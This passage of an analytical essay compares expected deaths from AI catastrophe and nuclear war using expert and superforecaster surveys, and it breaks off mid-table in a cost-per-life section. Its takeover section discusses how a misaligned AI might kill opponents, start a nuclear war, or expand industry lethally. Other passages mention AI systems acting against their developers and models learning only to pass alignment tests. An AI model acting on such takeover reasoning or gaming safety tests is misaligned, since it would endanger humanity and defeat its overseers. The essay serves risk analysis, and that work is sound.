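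The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel expect a much later arrival. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), collected in April and May 2026. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80% and, if it does come by then, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047 on the same condition. Once the experts' 20% chance of no AGI this century is included, their forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date is in the late 2050s.

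Part of the gap comes from the definition of AGI. To count as AGI in LEAP, a system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panellists predicted when more than half of them would agree that such a system existed. By contrast, a superhuman AI researcher needs to do only one kind of work inside one company, and nobody outside has to agree that it exists.

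Wording made an even larger difference in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the survey's median date for AGI was 2047 when AGI was defined as machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median was 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation, though that milestone sounds almost the same.

LEAP and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether AI can speed up research on its own successors enough for progress to keep accelerating. Their different definitions cannot explain the whole gap. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would be more capable than LEAP's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. LEAP's experts also answered about six months before Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to revise their forecasts.

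Superforecasters and experts have recently underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to put more weight on AGI arriving before 2050 than LEAP's experts did. LEAP's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey had closed. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions over 18 months and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. However, 18 months is a short record, and software tasks are only part of what AGI would have to do.

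Expected deaths depend on when AI becomes able to kill people on a vast scale, which could be later than any of these milestones. An AI that can do research but is confined to a company's computers has no factories or robots of its own. Ord's median of 2038 is more relevant because it is for AI capable of taking over the world.

### The chance of catastrophe once it arrives

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. It asked others for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause such an outcome, and their median answer was 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the difference shows how rough the estimates are. According to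 DailyAI, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

The 5% estimate is hard to convert into expected deaths because it includes permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Only one of the survey's four questions about such outcomes set a deadline, and it was a hundred years. The response rate was also low, at 15% according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. If researchers who worried about AI were three times as likely to reply as others, 40% of respondents putting the risk at 10% or more would correspond to only 18% of the whole field. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias, and its response rate was higher than the 4% in a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents.

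Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that such questions distract from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and loss of privacy. That may be a reason to spend money differently, but it isn't evidence about whether 5% is too high.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its 2022 tournament with a smaller study of why people disagree about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people, half of them very worried about AI and half not, to spend eight weeks reading about, debating and forecasting the risk of an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned participants were all experts in the subject.

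| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Both groups thought it would almost certainly arrive this century. Dividing each group's forecast of catastrophe by its forecast of arrival puts the chance of catastrophe after arrival at 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics, a 170-fold difference.

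The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly. They expected a long delay between powerful AI and AI that far surpasses people at everything, and they thought killing every human would remain difficult. They were also more confident that society would respond to danger. The concerned participants pointed out that humans, as a more intelligent species, drove many large mammals to extinction. The last two rows of the table show that much of the disagreement is about timing, which affects this comparison because an AI catastrophe in 2450 would kill nobody alive today.

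The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the study thought that if such an argument fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records, it is probably weak. Another pointed out that anyone predicting a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who expects past patterns to continue. Superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did, which weakens the first reader's point.

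Neither group represents experts in general. Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned experts. The 20% is therefore a well-considered estimate from the concerned side, and many AI researchers would give a lower one.

Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected even this question to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics in particular wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour instead of more theory.

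Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes a recent wave of incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions, after which OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety. These incidents don't show that AI could kill billions of people, but they happened three years after the sceptics made their forecast. Cotra adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to seize control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

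Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that this risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the evidence was far from good enough to rule out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it made no redactions.

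The low risk of an AI catastrophe in July 2026 is weak evidence about the risk in 2030, because limited capabilities keep models safe only temporarily. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found a low risk of catastrophe from the July models, but METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic lists possible sudden changes in larger models as a limitation of its analysis.

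Some prominent researchers have given estimates for periods short enough to compare with nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, suggested a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) quote this figure in *The Problem*, along with a later remark in which he put the existential threat above 50%. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%.

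A 10% chance of extinction within twenty years means 830 million expected deaths, about twenty times the 42 million expected from a US–Russian war if the chance of war is 0.1% a year, the middle rate. These researchers know the technology well, but they are among the people most worried about it. None of these figures comes from a calculation that others can check.

### Why an AI takeover might leave survivors

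Many estimates of AI risk, including Ord's, give the chance that humans lose control, which could happen without killing anyone. Coups, for example, often succeed with few deaths.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about 50% of people alive at the time, on average, and would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

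He thinks that if the AI had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industrial growth. Factories and power plants expanding at enormous speed could boil the oceans or strip the planet of living things. But the AI could spare people by moving them into shelters, which would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. Even a very weak preference for keeping people alive might therefore be enough for it to do so.

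He estimates the chance that people survive this expansion in steps:

1. The AI has an 85% chance of being at least slightly motivated to keep people alive. It might have picked up some concern for them in training, or expect a reward from other civilisations that care about them.
2. There is a 20% chance that a slight motive is not enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept a delay, several AIs might be racing one another, or the AI might never get round to such a minor priority.
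3. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, or roughly 70%.
4. Some AIs might care a great deal about people, and others might not want rapid growth. These possibilities raise the chance to about 75%.

That leaves a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Greenblatt also considers deaths during the takeover itself. An AI might find it easier to win if it killed many of its opponents, and failed attempts by other AIs could kill many more. If industrial growth does not cause extinction, he expects the struggle for control to kill about 25% of people on average. He adds a smaller risk that the AI actively wants people dead. Together these give a 25% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, an average loss of 35%:

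**25% + (75% × 35%) = 51%**

His definition of death includes altering people's minds so drastically, without their consent, that they become someone else. An ordinary count of deaths would be slightly lower.

Critics mainly disputed the idea that an AI's slight motive to spare people would save them. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader compared the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and so buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. An AI with a slight preference for human survival might likewise always find something it wanted more. Greenblatt replied that by caring slightly he meant being willing to give up a tiny share of one's resources, however rich one becomes. He thought most people would refuse to exterminate a weaker species to gain another galaxy.

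Another reader put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% instead of 85% in Greenblatt's first step lowers the chance of survival in his third step from 68% to 12%. During the discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity from about 25% to 35%.

Other critics thought the takeover itself would be deadlier. They argued that an AI only slightly stronger than humanity would be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and could remove those dangers by killing nearly everyone. Leaders of human coups usually avoid mass killing because they need people to rule, but an AI with enough robots would not need them. Greenblatt answered that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and that an AI that gained power gradually might never need to risk it. One reader suggested that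 an AI might start a nuclear war to make a takeover easier. Greenblatt guessed that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

In a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, one commenter put the death share at 89%. They thought partial extermination unlikely because people facing death would fight until they either stopped the AI or lost all means of defence. They compared this to plane accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the deadly ones kill everyone on board. They gave a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

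The 89% appears to leave out takeovers that kill almost nobody. If half of humanity dies in the 8% case, the average loss is 33% of people, which is 89% when divided by the 37% chance of a deadly outcome. If there were also a 10% chance of a takeover that killed fewer than 1% of people, the average share killed across all takeovers would be 33 divided by 47, or 70%. The disagreement with Greenblatt's 50% may therefore be smaller than it seems.

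MIRI is even more pessimistic and expects superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* was less pessimistic, and thought the chance that a takeover would cause billions of deaths was closer to 50% than 99%. No experiment can settle this disagreement, but researchers can study whether people's survival has any effect on what present models do when it conflicts with other goals.

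Greenblatt does not think moderate disagreements about the share of people an AI takeover would kill should change what people do. These disagreements make a modest difference to the comparison with nuclear war. If a US–Russian war accounts for 42 million expected deaths over twenty years, a takeover that kills half of humanity would account for as many at a probability of 1%, and one that kills 89% would do so at about 0.6%.

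### AI disasters short of takeover

AI could also help people kill one another without taking control itself. Franzen worries more about this than about extinction. The clearest way it could kill millions is through a pandemic, because AI might help someone make a dangerous pathogen that would otherwise take a team of specialists. Anthropic's report has a separate threshold for models that could help develop new biological or chemical weapons.

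Suppose AI-assisted attackers have a 1% chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 20 million people. That means 200,000 expected deaths a year, or about 4 million over twenty years. An additional 0.02% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity would add about 3 million over the same period, for a total of about 7 million. Takeovers that fail after doing serious damage would add more, and Greenblatt thinks these are more likely if many separate AIs go rogue.

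On these assumptions, pandemics would cause about a sixth as many expected deaths as a US–Russian war at the middle rate. However, the yearly chances of a pandemic are invented, and if they were six times higher, the expected deaths would be equal. Measures against pandemics would also save lives in natural outbreaks, which don't involve AI.

### Expected deaths from takeover by 2045

The next table combines the estimates for the AI's arrival, a catastrophe and the share of people it would kill into three cases. It covers roughly the next twenty years, ignores natural deaths and assumes that any catastrophe follows soon after the AI arrives.

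| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives by 2045 | 31% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | 0.13% | 5% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2045 | 0.04% | 3% | 18% |
| Death share | 100% | 50% | 89% |
| Expected deaths | 3 million | 125 million | 1.3 billion |

The low case uses LEAP's experts for the arrival date of AGI. Their forecasts imply about a 31% chance of AGI by 2045. The chance of catastrophe comes from the 2023 sceptics, and the death share is 100% because their forecasts covered only extinction or collapse. Applying Greenblatt's 50% as well would discount for survivors twice. Even this case may be too high for the sceptics, who did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force in the world for another four centuries.

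In the middle case, the 60% is a judgement consistent with Ord's median date of 2038. The 5% is the median from the AI Impacts survey, treated here as the chance of takeover once capable AI exists, and the death share is Greenblatt's. The high case assumes the AI Futures Project is roughly right about dates and uses Ord's 20% chance of losing control and the 89% death share from the LessWrong reply, though MIRI's researchers would give higher estimates.

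A US–Russian nuclear war over the same period accounts for 4 million expected deaths at the low rate, 42 million at the middle rate and 200 million at the high rate. AI and nuclear war therefore cause about the same number of expected deaths in the low cases, but AI causes three times as many in the middle cases and more than six times as many in the high ones. Someone who accepts the low estimate for one risk need not accept the low estimate for the other. The high nuclear rate gives about sixty times as many expected deaths as the low AI case, and the high AI case gives about thirty times as many as the middle nuclear rate.

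Someone unsure which AI case is right should average them, and the high case affects that average most. A one-in-ten chance that the high case is correct alone contributes 130 million expected deaths, three times the middle nuclear total. titotal's warning about very uncertain estimates applies here, because an exaggerated high case would exaggerate the average almost as much.

Between the low and high cases, the chance that very capable AI systems arrive rises about threefold, while the chance of catastrophe after they arrive rises 150-fold. Evidence about whether developers can keep these systems under control would therefore change the estimate far more than another revision of the arrival date. In the low case, the illustrative pandemics would kill about twice as many people as takeover.

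## Expected deaths when the same forecasters judge both risks

Combining one group's nuclear estimate with another group's AI estimate can distort the ranking, because some people expect more disasters of every kind. Differences in wording add to the problem. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Luisa Rodriguez, who produced the estimate of 5.5 billion deaths, recalls having to piece together "super differing, incomparable forecasts" of nuclear war. Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, had found that definitions of AI risk in earlier work ranged from AI annoying people to AI causing human extinction. His team spent about six months writing definitions for its own study.

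The comparison is fairer when the same people estimate both risks, using the same threshold and deadline. Someone who exaggerates every danger will then exaggerate both, and the ratio between the two estimates may still be about right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports this tendency among participants in its 2022 tournament. Those who gave higher estimates for AI also gave higher ones, on average, for nuclear weapons and biological risks.

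Ratios may also be reliable when the absolute figures are not. A reader of the announcement pointed out that the public's estimates of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of about a million when the Institute asked for odds instead of a percentage. An Institute staff member replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less sensitive to the wording. Nobody has tested that, and Karger told Rodriguez that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

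### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. In four stages, they made forecasts, shared them in teams, argued and revised. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades, so the Institute rewarded participants for predicting the others' forecasts for these later dates. It also offered money for persuasive arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

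The main questions were about a "10% catastrophe", an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median answers.

| Risk and forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 88 superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons, 13 nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| AI, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

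Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe by every date, though the ratio was fifty to one for 2030 and less than two to one for 2100. The experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely by 2030, but that an AI catastrophe was more likely by the later dates.

The two expert rows come from different people, so they don't show how the same forecasters judge both risks. Specialists may overestimate the danger they study, and the nuclear median comes from only 13 specialists. But the Forecasting Research Institute also published nuclear forecasts from 45 experts in other fields, probably including most of the AI experts, and their median for 2100 was also 8%. The experts' ranking of AI above nuclear war therefore does not seem to come from comparing worried AI specialists with calmer nuclear ones.

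The ranking is different for extinction. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and nuclear weapons 0.074%, while the experts gave AI 3% and nuclear weapons 0.55%. Both groups considered AI about five times as likely to end humanity. Superforecasters ranked nuclear extinction first only in their forecasts for 2030, at 0.001% against 0.0001% for AI. The experts gave both risks 0.02% by that date.

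The same superforecasters' estimates therefore make AI the higher priority for preventing extinction, but nuclear war the higher priority for preventing a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Their forecasts imply that 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with under 2% of nuclear ones.

In the teams' written arguments for these numbers, many forecasters started from a historical rate of zero nuclear catastrophes, because the bombs dropped on Japan killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Forecasters also disagreed about near misses, about whether the war in Ukraine had made the period unusually dangerous, and above all about nuclear winter. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted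 that even a global war would.

In Hadshar's summary of the teams' main arguments about AI, sceptics thought that killing so many people would be extremely hard, that people would defend themselves, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down millions in remote places. More worried forecasters replied that an AI might need to succeed only once and could have many ways to do it, from biological weapons to attacks on supply chains.

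After the tournament, superforecasters were asked how they would divide $50 billion among the risks in a world that spent nothing on catastrophes. They gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. But when asked to allocate an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers, they gave AI the largest share. They apparently thought nuclear war was the larger problem but that AI was more neglected.

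### Where the ranking flips

Calculating expected deaths from these chances requires a death toll for each catastrophe. As with Ord's estimates, the ratio of expected deaths is the ratio of the chances multiplied by the ratio of the tolls.

Either catastrophe would kill between a tenth of humanity and all of it, so their death tolls can differ by at most a factor of ten. For 2030, the superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe fifty times as likely as an AI one. Nuclear war would therefore account for at least five times as many expected deaths, even if every AI catastrophe killed everyone.

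For later dates, the ranking depends on how many people each catastrophe would kill. Each number in the next table is the ratio of the AI chance to the nuclear chance at which expected deaths are equal. AI ranks first if the forecast ratio is higher than that, and nuclear war if it is lower.

| Nuclear catastrophe kills | AI catastrophe kills 25% of people | AI catastrophe kills 50% | AI catastrophe kills everyone |
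|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2.1 billion | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 3.6 billion | 1.7 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 5.5 billion | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.66 |

The superforecasters' ratio for 2100 is 0.53 (2.13% divided by 4%), which puts AI first in six of the twelve cells. The experts' ratio is 1.5, which puts AI first in ten. On the experts' figures, nuclear war comes first only if it kills 3.6 billion people or more and an AI catastrophe kills a quarter of humanity.

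The central estimates from earlier sections are that a nuclear war would kill 2.1 billion people and an AI catastrophe would kill 50% of people. With those estimates, the superforecasters' ratio is almost exactly the break-even value of 0.51. The next table uses the same death tolls, and its last column counts only people alive today who would not already have died of something else.

| Expected deaths | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | By 2100, after natural deaths |
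|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, superforecasters | 11 million | 38 million | 84 million | 57 million |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.4 million | 30 million | 88 million | 55 million |
| Nuclear, experts | 21 million | 71 million | 170 million | 110 million |
| AI, experts | 15 million | 210 million | 500 million | 330 million |

The superforecasters' totals for 2100 are too close to rank. On the experts' figures, AI accounts for about three times as many expected deaths.

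Both tolls are probably somewhat low for this purpose, because they are averages that include events too small to count as 10% catastrophes. Greenblatt's 50% covers all AI takeovers, including those that kill hardly anyone, and the 2.1 billion includes some full-scale wars that would fall below the threshold.

We can also estimate the death tolls from the forecasters' own extinction figures if we assume that any catastrophe short of extinction kills 2.1 billion people, whichever risk causes it. The superforecasters' forecasts for 2100 then put nuclear weapons modestly ahead, with 89 million expected deaths compared with 68 million from AI. The experts' forecasts still put AI well ahead, with about 440 million expected deaths compared with about 200 million from nuclear weapons.

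The 10% threshold leaves out nuclear wars that could kill hundreds of millions of people. A tenth of today's population is 830 million, and Grilo estimates that even a large nuclear war would kill only about 730 million. Someone who doubts nuclear winter might therefore give a low chance of a 10% catastrophe while still expecting a war that kills hundreds of millions. If superforecasters gave a further 4% chance to a war that killed 300 million people, that would add 12 million expected deaths by 2100, enough to put nuclear war slightly ahead of AI. AI disasters below the threshold would add deaths too, so the comparison also depends on how common they are.

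### Natural deaths and late risks

The tournament asked for forecasts of the risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100, so the total to 2100 can be split into three periods and adjusted for natural deaths. At the survival rates used earlier, an average of about 99% of people alive today will still be alive in the years before 2030, 91% between 2030 and 2050, and 47% between 2050 and 2100. The calculation multiplies the risk in each period by the share still alive, and treats the 2022 forecasts as if they had been made today.

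For the superforecasters' AI forecast, the steps are:

1. The 0.01% risk before 2030 counts almost in full.
2. The next 0.72 percentage points fall between 2030 and 2050. Multiplied by 91%, they count as 0.66.
3. The last 1.40 points fall after 2050. Multiplied by 47%, they also count as 0.66.
4. The total is 1.32%, down from 2.13%. At a 50% death share, that is 55 million deaths.

Their nuclear forecast shrinks less, from 4% to 2.7%, because more of the risk comes early. Natural deaths reduce the expected deaths from AI by 38% and those from nuclear war by 32%. This difference is just enough to move nuclear war from slightly below AI to slightly above it. The experts expected a similar share of each risk to come after 2050, so both of their totals shrink by about a third and the total for AI remains higher.

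The discount depends on how long people live. If people alive today lived ten years longer, as the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP experts expect under rapid AI progress, more of them would still be alive when a late catastrophe happened.

### Two surveys with a lower threshold

Other groups have forecast both risks with thresholds that start at a million deaths. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the best guesses of participants at a July 2008 conference in Oxford on the chance that each cause would kill at least a given number of people before 2100.

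| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The forecasters judged nuclear war twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but AI five times as likely to kill everyone. Their median chance of AI killing a billion people was the same as that of AI causing extinction, which fits the all-or-nothing view of AI that Grilo's critics hold. With today's population, a 5% chance of extinction from AI comes to 415 million expected deaths. The 1% chance of extinction from nuclear war comes to 83 million. If nuclear wars that kill at least a billion people but not everyone kill 2.1 billion on average, they add about 190 million, for a total of about 270 million. Nuclear war would match AI's expected deaths if those wars killed about 3.7 billion people on average.

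This survey is much weaker evidence than the tournament. It was informal, and the participants had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they warned readers to expect several kinds of bias.

In October 2024, Samotsvety (2024) published seven forecasters' estimates of the chance that, within the next ten years, each danger would directly kill more than a million people in a single year. War of any kind had the highest chance, at 23%, while a third world war had 12% and AI had 10%. The forecasters did not estimate nuclear war separately, and their categories overlap. For example, deaths from a biological weapon that AI invented and an army used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war.

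Six forecasters answered the AI question, with estimates from 1% to 40%. One of the highest forecasters gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years. If it arrived, they gave a 70% chance that it would cause a million deaths, including deaths in wars fought with AI. If it didn't, they gave a 20% chance of such a disaster. Samotsvety combined the six answers with a geometric mean, but the simple average, about 17%, is more relevant to expected deaths.

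If we assume that a quarter of third world wars would turn nuclear and a third of those would become full-scale exchanges, the 12% forecast implies a 1% chance of full-scale nuclear war in ten years, the same as the middle rate of 0.1% a year, and about 21 million expected deaths. At Samotsvety's 10%, AI disasters would match that total if they killed 210 million people on average. That would be roughly the average if one disaster in twenty were a takeover that killed half of humanity and the rest were much smaller. But the survey had no question about the share of disasters that would be takeovers, and forecasters who mostly had smaller disasters in mind might put it far below one in twenty.

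### How well the 2022 forecasts have held up

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, and that both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend.

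Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the chance each group had given to what actually happened. The first three rows cover tests of language models in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
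| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the danger from AI depends on very capable systems, as the superforecasters thought, faster progress would bring it forward. In a survey of 78 of them after the tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI arrives by 2070. They gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by then. By 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel had a median date of 2047 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, although the two surveys defined AGI differently.

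If the chance of a 10% catastrophe rose by the same factor as the chance of extinction, the superforecasters' estimate for AI would rise from 2.13% to about 9.5%. That is 2.4 times their estimate for a nuclear catastrophe, enough to put AI first in eleven of the twelve cells of the grid. At the central tolls, AI would cause about 390 million expected deaths by 2100, compared with 84 million from nuclear war. The survey had no question on whether AGI would also make nuclear war more likely, so the true gap could be smaller.

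Superforecasters were wrong about the speed of AI progress, but that does not show they were wrong about its danger. The Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risk. Other results favour the lower estimates. Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower risks. Among the top fifth of experts on this measure, only five people, the median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, compared with 12% among all the experts. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

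The makeup of the expert group is a reason to discount its 12%. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. One reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unconventional ideas. The superforecasters' 2.13% is also questionable, because it relied on a view of AI timelines that superforecasters no longer hold.

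### The LEAP forecasts of 2026

To separate the danger of AI from the speed of its progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, run between 19 May and 10 June 2026, asked panellists to estimate the risk if progress by 2030 was slow and if it was rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's estimate of the chance of a 10% catastrophe directly caused by AI.

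| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | about 30% | 67% |

The slow-progress figure for 2100 is close to what superforecasters said in 2022, and the rapid-progress figure is close to what AI experts said. Much of the disagreement in the tournament may therefore have been about how fast AI would advance. Panellists also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one killed a tenth of humanity. Both groups thought a smaller disaster was likely, with the median expert giving a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

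The survey has no separate figure for nuclear war, but its other figures imply a rough upper limit. With rapid progress, the median chance of a 10% catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. Subtracting the 10% for AI leaves about 5% for everything else. Subtracting medians is inexact, but AI's 67% share of the risk, which the Institute calculated for each respondent separately, gives the same result. Even if nuclear war accounted for the whole 5%, its expected deaths would be 105 million, assuming 2.1 billion deaths per war. Expected deaths from AI would be about four times as high, at 415 million, assuming a catastrophe that kills half of all people.

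If AI progress is slow, a 2% risk from AI that makes up 30% of the total risk implies a total of about 6.7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. AI would then account for 83 million expected deaths. Nuclear war would account for more only if it made up more than about four-fifths of the remaining risk. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters attributed less than three-fifths of the non-AI risk to nuclear war and most of the rest to pandemics.

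Some of the deaths that respondents attributed to AI might come from nuclear weapons. Those who gave AI a large share of the total argued that AI was becoming involved in so many dangers that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. If a fifth of the AI risk in the rapid scenario consisted of nuclear wars that AI set off, counting those wars as nuclear would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe to 8% and raise the upper limit for nuclear war to 7%. AI would still account for more expected deaths, about 330 million compared with at most 150 million for nuclear war.

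In 2025, the average expert surveyed in *Introducing LEAP* gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, which leaves about half for something in between. Progress since then looks more like the rapid scenario. AI can now often complete very large software tasks when the results are easy to check, which goes well beyond assisting people. METR's findings about Anthropic's faster progress also fit the rapid scenario better. But that scenario also requires AI to match the best humans at physical work by 2030, and progress in software is little evidence that it will.

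A 6% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, halfway between the two scenarios, would mean about 250 million expected deaths from AI. To match that, nuclear war would have to account for the entire remaining 5% catastrophic risk and kill about five billion people if it happened.

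## The cost of saving a living person by reducing each risk

AI accounts for more expected deaths than nuclear war in many of the comparisons so far. That does not make it the better place for the next dollar, which depends on how many of those deaths the dollar would prevent:

**Cost per life saved = cost of the programme ÷ (expected deaths × share of the risk that the programme removes)**

Over the next twenty years, the middle estimates are 125 million expected deaths from an AI takeover and 42 million from a US–Russian war. Suppose $1 billion could remove 0.1% of the AI risk or 0.6% of the nuclear risk. Spending the money on AI would save 125,000 people, while spending it on preventing the war would save about 250,000. The share of a risk that a given sum can remove is called the risk's tractability, and researchers know even less about tractability than about the size of either risk.

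### Lifland's comparison

Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, estimated what it costs to save a living person in several ways. Lifland, who later worked on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, doubted that existential risks ("x-risks") would be a clear priority for someone who gave future people no weight. He took the cost for global health from GiveWell and worked out the others:

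| Cause | Cost of removing 1% of the risk | Chance this century | People killed | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $3 billion | 10% | 8 billion | $375 |
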